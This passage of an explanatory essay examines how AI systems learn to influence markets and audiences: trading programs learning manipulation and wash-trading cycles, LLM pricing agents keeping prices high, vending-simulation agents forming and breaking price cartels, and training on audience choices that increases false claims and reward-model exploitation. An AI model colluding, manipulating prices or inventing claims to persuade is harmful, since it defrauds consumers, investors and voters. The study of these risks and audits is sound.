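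Tsaknaki and colleagues' results are stronger evidence that the learned strategy makes money than that the program discovered manipulation from how prices responded. The program's reward at each step was S_t·v_t − κ·v_t², which is not its cash profit. At a positive price this formula rewards buying more than selling, and the rules required the program to sell everything at the end. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign of the first term, the program learned to sell first instead. Both directions can be profitable in this market, but the reward seems to have pushed the program towards trading one way and then reversing. Unlike Mizuta, they also didn't train the same program on fixed prices.

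### What keeps manipulation cycles going

Mizuta's program relied on trend-followers, while the round trip relied on small orders having large effects. Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, built a market with both. One large institution traded among 20,000 small investors who tended to buy after prices rose. A day's net demand D changed the price by the proportion

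λ·√(D / V₀),

where V₀ is the normal daily volume and λ is 0.008. Demand equal to a quarter of the normal volume raises the price by 0.4 per cent, and demand equal to the full volume raises it by only 0.8 per cent. Four quarter-sized purchases on separate days would therefore add about 1.6 per cent, while selling the same total in one day would take off about 0.8 per cent.

Zhou and colleagues used an evolutionary method to train a small neural network that traded for the institution. Over 2,000 trading days, the network typically completed nine cycles. In each cycle, it bought for about 26 days, pushed the price up for 38, sold for 130 and waited for 28. It made money in all 20 test runs, with an average return of 37.7 per cent. The main training included a bonus for completing cycles, but a network retrained on its final return alone still completed 6 to 11 cycles.

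The network bought and sold at the same time to push the price up. This is wash trading, which is illegal in US futures markets, and an exchange can look for it by checking whether the same party is on both sides of a trade. But when Zhou and colleagues removed the effect of wash trades on prices, the institution's average return rose slightly, from 36.7 to 39.7 per cent, so a rule against wash trades alone would not have stopped the manipulation.

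The claim that square-root impact is "necessary" comes from a simplified set of equations for the same market. In these equations, once the institution has enough capital, its trading and the price settle into a self-sustaining cycle. The cycle is almost the same size even with no small investors in the market. If impact is proportional to order size instead, the cycle never begins, however much capital the institution has. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the square-root curve being very steep near zero, so that even small orders have a noticeable effect.

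The equations give the requirements for repeated cycles in this model, not for all manipulation, because the trained network also made money with too little capital for a self-sustaining cycle. Zhou and colleagues contradict themselves about proportional impact, stating in one place that it makes a market of small investors stable under all conditions, and in another that it makes such a market unstable when investors follow one another even moderately. More capital did not always help the institution. Of the four smaller amounts they tested, the most profitable was worth 2 per cent of the tradable shares, because larger orders cost more to execute.

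### Why spoofing law looks at intent

A trader can also move prices without buying or selling much. In spoofing, she places large orders she means to cancel, so that other traders see supply or demand that isn't there. The US Congress banned this in 2010, defining it as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution".

In *USA v. Michael Coscia*, Judge Ripple (2017) described how Coscia, a trader, did this with a program he had commissioned. He would place a small order to sell five copper contracts just above the market price, then large orders to buy at rising prices below it. The apparent demand drew in a buyer for his five contracts. He then reversed the procedure, using large sell orders to buy five contracts back for less, and cancelled the large orders. The sequence took about two thirds of a second. He repeated it tens of thousands of times and made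 $1.4 million. A court sentenced him to three years in prison.

Coscia objected that high-frequency traders cancel 98 per cent of their orders, so nothing concrete distinguished his orders from theirs. The appeal court replied that the difference was intent. A trader who places a fill-or-kill order, for example, wants the trade but cancels if she can't have all of it immediately. But the court inferred that Coscia never wanted his large orders filled, partly because other traders on the Chicago exchange filled 0.08 per cent of them, compared with 36 per cent of his small orders. It also relied on the design of his program, which cancelled the large orders after a fraction of a second, when someone began to fill them, or once the small order had gone through. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy".

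The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, reads the law the same way. Its *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013) says that recklessness is not enough for spoofing, and that a trader may cancel an order as part of a good-faith attempt to trade. A single instance can break the law if the trader had the required intent. An industry association had complained that many legitimate practices would be "objectively indistinguishable" from the banned ones unless the CFTC also required an intent to manipulate. The CFTC refused to add that requirement but said it would consider the market context and the trader's pattern of activity.

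Later decisions from the same appeal court have done little to help spoofers. The court saw no relevant difference between orders placed by hand and by computer, Bloomberg Law's *Spoofing Market Manipulation Cases Set Stage for More Enforcement* reports. In August 2025 it rejected three former JPMorgan traders' argument that their spoofing was not fraud, according to *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*, a summary by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

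Someone assessing an AI may therefore be unable to tell from a single output whether it is lawful. An order for 50 contracts, cancelled half a second later, looks the same whether the trader changed her mind or never intended to buy. A long series of orders gives more evidence of how the trader chose them. But with a learned program, there may be no written instructions to build a decoy and no programmer who remembers being asked for one. The best substitute for that evidence is probably the program's training history, including what it was rewarded for and whether prices reacted to its orders.

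That history might not satisfy a court. Mizuta cites the legal scholar Gregory Scopino's view that, under US rules, someone who builds an AI trader without intending to manipulate a market may not be responsible if the trader does. The round trips the programs learned also do not meet the definition of spoofing, because they consist of completed trades. Other laws against manipulation, which the CFTC treats as separate provisions, might cover them.

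Some trading rules don't depend on intent. In the proposal that preceded its guidance, the CFTC treated buying at more than the lowest available offer as an offence regardless of the trader's purpose. A program can check an order against a rule like that before sending it, but such a check can't determine whether a trader wants the order filled.

### Training only on fixed records

Manipulation is hard to detect in the output, so one could try to prevent it in training by using only recorded prices. A program trained this way can profit from price movements that happened anyway, but it earns nothing for causing one. The round-trip formula no longer has the term that rewards the trader for moving the price, and more searching won't restore it.

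The protection lasts only as long as other traders' real reactions don't affect the score. A firm that trains 50 programs on fixed records, runs them all with real money and keeps the most profitable may end up with one that happens to start price rises. Training on records of the firm's own orders could also reward manipulation, because they show how prices moved after it traded. The planner with 5,000 such orders found profitable manipulation at low volatility. A backtest with a realistic formula for permanent price impact could reward it too.

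A small trader loses almost nothing by learning from fixed price records, because her orders barely move prices. A large trader loses more. Suppose a fund has 20 steps to buy 20 units in the market that Tsaknaki and colleagues describe. A backtest that ignores the fund's effect on prices shows no difference between buying everything at once and buying one unit per step. In that market, the effect would cost the fund 0.12 if it bought everything at once and 0.025 if it bought one unit per step.

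The developer can recover most of that difference without rewarding manipulation by charging the program for temporary impact but otherwise treating prices as fixed. Round trips then lose money on average, and the cheapest way to buy 20 units is one per step, for 0.025. If the program also took permanent impact into account, its best plan with equal purchases would be to buy in 11 steps, for about 0.0215. Leaving out permanent impact therefore costs the fund 0.0035, while ignoring all impact could cost it nearly 0.1. This method is a narrow case of withholding credit for influence during training. The numbers depend on this market's parameters, and the loss from ignoring permanent impact would be greater where that impact was larger.

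If the job is only to buy, the developer could instead let the program forecast its full effect on prices but forbid it to sell. The program would then use the forecast to keep the price down, and couldn't push the price up and then sell. This restriction wouldn't suit a fund that wants trading profits in general, since that requires both buying and selling. Such a fund would give up some profit by training the program on fixed prices, but part of the lost profit would have come from manipulation.

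Developers still have reason to want markets that react, since fixed price records can badly mislead a large trader about what a strategy will earn. The simulated stock market in *Towards Evology* (2023) lets users test a strategy while other funds respond, and its designers hope to use it in automated searches for new strategies. If such a search ranks strategies by profit alone, a more realistic simulator will also make it better at finding manipulative ones. A shop that sets its prices every day faces a similar problem even with real records, because its rivals' past prices were partly responses to its own.

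## Pricing against rivals: influence through repeated moves

If two shops set prices day after day, each can learn from the other's past prices what is likely to happen if it cuts its own. Sellers can therefore influence one another through prices alone, without making arguments or promises.

### Two shops

Suppose two shops sell similar goods that cost them nothing to supply. Each morning they set their prices at the same time, and each shop then sells

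10 − 2 × (its own price) + (its rival's price)

units. If the rival charges r, a price of p earns p(10 − 2p + r), so the best price for that day is (10 + r)/4. The equilibrium price is $3.33, where each shop is already charging its best price against the other. The shops would earn the most in total if both charged $5.

| First shop's price | Rival's price | First shop's profit | Rival's profit |
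|---|---|---|---|
| $3.33 | $3.33 | $22.20 | $22.20 |
| $5.00 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $25.00 |
| $3.75 | $5.00 | $28.10 | $18.80 |

A shop whose pricing system is scored only on today's profit will charge $3.75 when its rival charges $5. If the rival uses the same kind of system, it will respond with $3.44, the first shop will drop to $3.36, and prices will settle at $3.33.

Now suppose the rival will charge $5 for as long as the first shop does, but will charge $3.33 for good after any cut. Undercutting gains the first shop about $3.10 once and costs it about $2.80 on every later day. Let δ be the value of a dollar of tomorrow's profit compared with a dollar of today's. Holding the price at $5 is at least as good as undercutting if

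25/(1 − δ) ≥ 28.125 + 22.22·δ/(1 − δ),

which is true when δ is about 0.53 or more. A shop that expects to stay in business will value tomorrow's profit almost as highly as today's, and a program that resets its prices every hour has even less reason to discount the next round.

The shop that stays at $5 gives up $3.10 in profit today because its price will affect the rival's price tomorrow, so it is influencing the rival. If the rival were going to charge $5 regardless, the same shop would undercut it every day. Moving from $3.33 to $5 raises the price customers pay by 50 per cent but the shops' profits by only 12.5 per cent.

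### Programs that keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) found that programs could learn to keep prices high when each was instructed only to maximise its own profit. The programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. They learned to charge more than the equilibrium price, to respond to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices, and then to return slowly to high prices.

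Other researchers doubted how much these results meant. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) cites one team that traced them to programs trying too few alternatives, and another that found too little evidence that Q-learning systematically learns to collude. The programs also needed long and costly training, and competitors could easily exploit them. However, a study of German petrol stations found that prices rose substantially in two-station markets after both stations switched to algorithmic pricing.

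Language models don't need the long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 set prices against each other for 300 rounds, in a market much like the one Calvano and colleagues used. Each round, each model received its cost, its own recent sales and profits, both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, and notes it had written to itself. The models could not exchange messages and were not told that the rival was a program.

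Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs for each. Both made maximising the user's long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the model to explore different strategies. The first added that it should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The second added that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the equilibrium level with either version, but the first led to substantially higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. Missing information did not cause the difference, since models given the first version said yes all 20 times when Fish and colleagues asked whether undercutting usually sells more.

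In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the first version with a newer model, GPT-5.2. The effect persisted despite the model's better reasoning, with an average price of 1.79, compared with 1.47 in equilibrium and 1.92 for a monopolist.

It is less certain that the models kept prices high by influencing each other. Their notes sometimes warned against starting a price war, so Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced the notes with such a warning. Prices rose by about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup. Replacing the notes with ones about undercutting lowered prices by about as much. Both replacements also erased the model's other notes, but that can't explain their opposite effects.

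In practice, the models retaliated mildly. With the first set of instructions, a model lowered its price by about 10 cents in the round after its rival cut by a dollar. If the rival kept its price down, the estimates imply that the model would eventually lower its own by about 20 cents. Retaliation that small would not keep the price at $5 in the two-shop example. If one shop cut its price to $3.75, its rival would drop only to $4.75, and the first shop would earn $27.20 a day instead of $25. When Fish and colleagues gave each seller a different set of instructions, the seller with the second set charged less and earned more than its rival. Fear of a price war may therefore have kept prices up more than the actual risk of one did, although the models might retaliate more harshly against a large cut than these averages suggest.

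Asking a model to be less patient didn't help either. Fish and colleagues changed the second set of instructions to state that profit received sooner is always preferable, and the average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685. They did not specify how strong the preference should be, and a shop with a δ of 0.9 would satisfy the instruction while holding its price at $5. This change is a much weaker intervention than scoring a system on today's profit alone.

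### Cartels among vending machines

Models that can send messages have also formed cartels openly. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation run by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, in which an agent manages a vending machine's stock, prices and suppliers for a year. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. TechFeed reports that the agents can email one another, trade and transfer money, and that they know their rivals are AIs.

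Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got all three of its rivals to agree to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water, according to Claude World, an unofficial site. Futurism also reports the $3 water price and quotes the model's comment, "My pricing coordination worked!" Collusion has not declined steadily in later models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, but less than earlier models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5, another Anthropic model, was the only one to start price collusion in an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and a larger share of its emails concerned coordination.

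Some agents used price agreements to undercut their rivals. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a contest in which every agent was buying drinks for $1.50. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent a bottle to have the lowest price in the market. Anthropic's Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. At one point, Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but it later moved towards similar schemes.

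The rules of the contest probably encouraged these betrayals. *Andon Labs*, a summary of the company's tests for Anthropic, describes instructions that threatened the less profitable agents with shutdown. A shop that only needs to finish ahead of its rival gains no lead when both charge $5, but undercutting puts it $9.40 ahead in a day. Ordinary businesses don't usually face that rule, so the tests are better evidence that models will propose and join cartels than of how long they would last.

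### Why courts look for an agreement

The vending agents' emails would matter a great deal in an American court. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) explains that courts generally require an express agreement before finding sellers liable for collusion, and that high prices sellers reach without communicating are not illegal in themselves. Sol's proposed price floor is the kind of evidence a court looks for, while the models that Fish and colleagues studied would leave no such evidence.

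In 1988, Judge Breyer gave a practical reason for this gap. He did not think such pricing was desirable, but he asked how a court could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". A firm that ignored its rivals would price badly, and a judge can't easily tell whether a firm kept its price high to influence its rivals or merely predicted what they would charge.

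Governments have approached pricing software in two ways. In 2024, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that it let them share confidential information and align their rents. That case fits the older law because the landlords allegedly communicated through the software. San Francisco instead banned using algorithms to set rents, so no one has to prove an agreement or an effect on prices. Hartline and colleagues object that such a ban also rules out algorithms that would make the market more competitive.

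Companies may also have to understand the pricing software they use. In a May 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, the Justice Department official Daniel Glad said that a company has no serious antitrust compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works, and that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Asking the model how it will behave is not enough. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it replied that it would not, although GPT-4 had kept prices high in their experiments.

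### High prices without threats

Legislators could go further and forbid pricing programs that punish rivals for cutting prices. But Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) proved in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that prices can stay high without such punishment, which many economists regard as essential to collusion.

In the simplest market, two sellers with no costs compete for one buyer, who will pay up to $1 and buys from whoever is cheaper. Each seller can gain by slightly undercutting the other, so the equilibrium price is close to zero. The first seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which learns from experience until it earns, on average, about as much as the best single price would have earned. The second draws each price at random from the same fixed distribution, whatever happens in the market.

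Suppose the second seller's price is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $1. If the first charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at 50 cents, so it learns to charge that and earns 25 cents a round. The second seller makes the sale in the half of rounds when its price is below 50 cents, at an average price of 25 cents, so it earns 12.5 cents a round. The buyer pays 37.5 cents on average, though competition should have brought the price almost to zero.

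The second seller can do better with a more carefully chosen distribution. In numerical calculations by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, the best one leads the learner to charge nearly $1. Each seller then earns about 37 cents a round, and the buyer pays about 74 cents. The sellers' strategies are close to an equilibrium of the whole repeated game, so neither could gain much by switching to another algorithm. Prices stay high because one seller doesn't learn. When both sellers use common learning algorithms, prices fall to the competitive level.

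The two-shop market shows the same effect on a smaller scale. If one shop fixes its price at $3.57 and the other learns its best response, $3.39, the first earns $22.30 and the second earns $23.00. Both earn slightly more than in equilibrium, and the follower gains more than the leader.

The second seller's program is a list of prices and probabilities. It doesn't store the rival's prices or have a rule for responding to them. If the seller chose that list because it would lead the learner to charge more, the seller is influencing the learner, but the evidence is in how the seller chose the list. Another seller could adopt the same list without thinking about the rival, and the two programs would be identical. Mizuta's pump and dump was also a fixed list, in that case of trades.

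In *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, Hartline (2026) accepts the result but objects to calling it collusion. He argues that collusion requires at least two participants, and that the learner is only responding sensibly to the prices it faces. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues reply in effect that both sellers are optimising, since neither has a better algorithm available. Hartline argues that optimising over the whole repeated game is the behaviour regulators need to curb. He concedes that they may struggle to tell a manipulative seller from a naive one, and concludes that they must restrain both.

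### Auditing the record of prices

Hartline and colleagues designed an audit that avoids the question of intent. It judges a seller by whether its prices were close to the best available, given what its rivals actually charged. The measure is called calibrated regret:

R = max_σ (1/T) · Σ [u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)].

Here p_t is the price the seller charged in round t, T is the number of rounds, and u_t(p) is the profit that a price of p would have earned in round t. The rule σ replaces each price with another, such as "whenever you charged $5, charge $3.75 instead". The seller's regret, R, is the average gain from the best such rule. It should approach zero for a seller that learns to respond well. If every seller's regret approaches zero, prices become competitive.

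If both shops charge $5, each has a regret of about $3.10 a round and fails the audit. At $3.33, neither has any regret. The seller that draws its prices at random also fails, as Hartline and colleagues point out. In the simple version of that example, it earns 12.5 cents a round but could have earned almost 50 cents by always charging just under the learner's price.

The result depends on holding the rivals' prices fixed. A different measure, policy regret, accounts for how rivals would react. The shop that holds at $5 has no policy regret if a cut would make its rival charge $3.33 from then on, because the shop would earn less by cutting. Hartline and colleagues therefore regard algorithms that minimise policy regret as a problem. Under their own measure, which is close to the order Breyer thought no court could enforce, a seller can predict its rivals' prices as accurately as possible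 but gets no credit for changing them.

A simpler test would compare the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned, but sellers with useful private information could evade it. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, one seller always charges 0.66. The other can recognise buyers who won't pay much, and charges them 0.30 while charging everyone else 0.66. No single price would have earned the second seller more, so it passes the simpler test. The full audit checks the rounds at 0.66 separately and shows that 0.60 would have earned more in those rounds.

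For an auditor to estimate what other prices would have earned, the program must sometimes try other prices at random and record the probability of each, along with its prices and sales. If it has a 1% chance of charging $3.75 in each round, the auditor can estimate sales at that price by giving the rounds in which it does so a hundred times their normal weight. Hartline and colleagues show that a good algorithm can collect this data with little loss of profit. Their refined audit doesn't require a program to try every price, but it uses the highest regret consistent with the data, so a seller can't pass by leaving out informative prices.

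The audit's most serious weakness is that the auditor may not know the seller's costs. If each unit cost a shop $2.50, $5 would be its best price against a rival at $5. So two shops with no costs could both charge $5 and pass if the auditor considered a cost of $2.50 plausible. This can happen even if nobody lies to the auditor. Hartline and colleagues simulated Q-learning sellers that used their true costs and still reached high prices. These sellers passed when the auditor allowed a wide enough range of costs. Hartline and colleagues recommend that regulators investigate which costs are reasonable in the market. A seller can also pass while ignoring information that would have led it to charge less.

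Some innocent sellers will fail the audit, because a shop that charges too much out of incompetence also has high regret. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) acknowledges that the audit catches algorithms that make statistical mistakes as well as those that learn to retaliate. Hartline and colleagues consider this acceptable because good pricing algorithms are readily available. The audit also needs a lot of data, so it suits busy online markets better than a shop that changes its prices once a week.

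Passing the audit doesn't certify the program, either. Suppose a seller tosses a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one, and gets the competitive one. The seller passes because the audit covers only what happened in that run. Hartline and colleagues argue that no test based only on observable data could do more. A good record in one market therefore gives a developer only weak evidence of what the same system would do against different rivals.

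The audit restricts only what sellers gain by influencing one another. A seller could pass it and still profit from an advertisement that made customers willing to pay more, because the audit takes each day's demand as given.

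## Marketing and campaigning: training on what audiences choose

Sellers advertise to change demand. Suppose two shops sell protective cases for the same watch at the same price. A customer who reads both product pages will buy one case, and her choice depends on the text. Neither seller has to affect the other, because they are competing for the customer. Lawyers similarly compete to persuade a judge, but an opposing lawyer will attack a false statement, while a shop rarely uses its advertising to correct what a rival says about the rival's own product.

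A seller could give an AI at least three instructions. "Describe the case accurately and clearly" is output-directed. A checker can compare the text with the manufacturer's specification, and the system gains nothing if more customers buy. "Write copy that advertising experts would rate highly" gives the system a reason to predict and please the experts, who are not the customers. "Write copy that outsells the rival's" scores the system on how customers respond. Saying that the case is waterproof can raise that score even if it's false, as long as customers believe it.

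### Training on a simulated audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win contests like this. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 training items and 1,024 test items.

GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 characters, each with a short biography. Each character read two rival messages, wrote down some thoughts about them and chose one.

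El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model wrote two drafts, the audience voted, and the model learned to reproduce the winning draft and the reasoning that led to it. Text feedback also trained the model to predict what each character in the audience would think of the drafts. Rejection fine-tuning doesn't teach a model to predict its audience, but it can still teach the model to influence them.

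For example, if 1 per cent of drafts contain a false claim, and these drafts beat honest ones 60 per cent of the time, about 1.2 per cent of the winning drafts will contain a false claim. Even though nobody asked for false claims, one round of selection has raised their rate by a fifth.

After training, each model competed against its untrained version, and GPT-4o checked the messages for several kinds of harm. All figures in the table are percentages:

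| | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: contests won | – | 50.1 | 50.5 | – | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: contests won | – | 52.4 | 53.0 | – | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
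| Elections: populism | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Social media: contests won | – | 55.4 | 57.5 | – | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

The paper's abstract misleadingly pairs some results from different models. It reports a 6.3 per cent increase in sales alongside a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from two versions of Llama. The version that gained 6.3 points had only 5.7 per cent more misrepresentation, while the text-feedback version, which had the 14.0 per cent rise, gained 5.9 points. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain of 4.9 points with increases in disinformation and populism from a version of Qwen that gained only 2.4.

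The relative increases also sound larger than the absolute ones. With text feedback, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation rose by 40 per cent, from 0.91 to 1.27 per cent, or about four more pitches in 1,024. Its rate of social media disinformation nearly tripled, from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, or about 32 more posts.

A difference of four pitches could easily be chance. By a rough calculation that treats the messages as independent, Qwen's increases in social media disinformation are clearly too large to be chance, but most of the other changes could individually be chance. Llama's disinformation on social media fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent with text feedback, even though its posts became more popular. Harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, and this overall pattern is better evidence than any single comparison.

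"Disinformation" here means only numbers that were not in the source text, as judged by GPT-4o. For example, one post gave the death toll of a bombing in Quetta as 80 when the article said at least 78. This check could flag a true number that the source omitted and miss a false statement that contained no number. The populism test checked for charged phrases like "take back", which a candidate can use without saying anything untrue.

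El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second audience, whose members were described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The average gains in contests won were larger than with the first audience in all three tasks. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, by averages of 18.0 and 19.3 per cent, but disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7 per cent. Training on an audience's choices can make a model more competitive without increasing every kind of harm.

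They also tested whether real people shared the simulated customers' preferences. Thirty-eight participants compared pitches for 49 products. In 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent), they preferred the pitch from Llama trained with text feedback to the one from the untrained model. The figure in the simulation was 55.9 per cent. The result is somewhat less certain than El and Zou's significance test implies, because the test treats 925 judgements by 38 people as independent. The participants also bought nothing, and the comparison does not show whether the false claims helped.

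A seller who kept the untrained Llama would make about 44 of every 100 sales against a rival who had trained it, so each seller has a reason to train. If both did, the advantage would disappear and each would make about 50, but customers would probably read slightly more false pitches than before. Training also takes little computing power, since one run took one or two hours on a single graphics processor.

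### What the instruction to stay truthful achieved

The prompts instructed the models not to mislead, telling them to write a pitch "staying true to the provided description" and to stay faithful to the candidate's biography and to the facts of the article. These instructions probably helped, as at least 97 per cent of sales pitches in the main experiment passed the check even after training. But the models occasionally broke the instructions even before training, and the training did not reward following them.

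The simulated customers saw the two pitches but not the product description, so they couldn't penalise a pitch for inventing details. In one case, Llama or Qwen had to sell a watch case whose description didn't mention its material. The untrained model's pitch didn't mention it either. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch referred to "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it referred to "soft and flexible silicone material". If such a pitch wins, it becomes a training example in which the prompt tells the model to stay faithful to the description but the answer invents a detail. Many such examples could teach the model that the instruction allows this.

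Selection for sales may not have caused all of the harm. Qwen's misrepresentation rose although its sales barely increased, which is odd if customers wanted invented details. Further training of any kind may have made the model less careful. A model trained on randomly chosen drafts would have helped separate these explanations, but El and Zou compared the trained models only with each other and with the untrained ones.

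An instruction that works before outcome-based training may work less well afterwards, so developers need to test it again. El and Zou suggest checking for harm during training as well, though they warn that no set of individual checks can cover every way a model might misbehave. Some companies also restrict the training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the election task but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

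### Advertisements trained on clicks

Meta has trained a model on the choices of real audiences. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, which suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. The advertiser can run, edit or ignore the suggestions.

To score ad text, Jiang and colleagues used old advertisements for which people had tried several texts with the same picture and the same target audience. They formed about 7 million pairs and marked the text with the higher click rate in each. From these pairs they trained a reward model, a program that gives each text a score r, so that the probability of text 1 getting more clicks than text 2 is

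1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

On pairs it hadn't seen, the reward model picked the more successful text about 57 per cent of the time, where guessing would achieve 50. Jiang and colleagues then trained the ad-writing model to maximise

r − β·KL − α·length.

The KL term measures how far the model has moved from its earlier way of writing, and the last term penalises long text. The constants β and α set the size of the penalties.

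The test ran for ten weeks in early 2024 with 34,849 American advertisers. About half, chosen at random, got AdLlama. The rest got a model that imitated advertisements that contractors and a larger AI had rewritten under instructions such as "make clear". Those instructions are much closer to the first two for the watch case than to the third, so the comparison gives a rough estimate of what an outcome score adds for a real business.

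AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7 per cent, from about 3.1 to 3.3 per cent, or two more clicks in every 1,000 views. The result was statistically significant, though not by a wide margin (p = 0.03). Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 per cent more versions of their ads, which suggests they liked its proposals. Jiang and colleagues compared clicks, views and the numbers of ads and versions, so the test doesn't show whether the ads became less accurate or sold more. Purchases were too rare to train on, and an ad that overpromises may attract clicks from people who then don't buy.

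When the ad-writing model was trained on clicks for too long, its text became irrelevant or repetitive while the reward model's scores kept rising. This was probably because the ad-writing model had begun to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Jiang and colleagues therefore used a second reward model and a small number of human judgements to choose an earlier version.

AdLlama learned entirely from fixed records. In trading, learning from fixed prices protects against influence, but AdLlama's records don't offer that protection because they show how people reacted to each text, through their clicks, and training rewards those reactions.

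The advertiser's approval doesn't remove the problem either, and it could introduce another. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a later version could weight a text's expected clicks by the chance that the advertiser selects it. Drexler warned about this product, p(a)·V(a), in the case of advice. Here it would reward catering to the advertiser's taste.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Political campaigns can also use AI to talk with voters individually. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. They checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that about 81 per cent were accurate.

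Researchers tried two ways of making Llama models more persuasive. The first was to train the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This training had no significant effect on persuasion, but the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points. The second was to have the model draft at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one that a reward model predicted would change the person's opinion most. Selecting replies this way moved opinions by a further 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

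The most persuasive conversations were usually those with the most checkable claims, whether or not the claims were true. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it more persuasive, but for one version of GPT-4o it also cut the share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 per cent. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to fabricate information, its claims became less accurate and it was no more persuasive. Accuracy may therefore fall because the model is making more claims, not because lies are more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to make more claims runs short of accurate ones.

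In a later experiment, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with people who persuade professionally or in competition. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more. After coaching in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind.

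When the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as the coached debaters, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it lost its lead over them. These models had no special training on this audience, only instructions to provide information.

The results also cast some doubt on expert ratings as a substitute for sales. In 71 per cent of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the others. If experts overrate such methods, a system trained on their ratings will favour those methods too much. The seller may lose some customers as a result, though this is not obviously bad for the customers.

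In a test with real money, 18 professional fundraisers and Claude Opus 4.6 asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p, compared with a conversation about something else. Neither effect was detectable when people made a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The effects on political opinions also faded. Among people who answered again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign that speaks to voters the day before an election would not need the effect to last for months.

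Hackenburg and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. An audience this poor at noticing falsehoods can't supply the missing penalty for invented silicone, even if its members dislike being misled.

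### Is a rule against falsehood enough?

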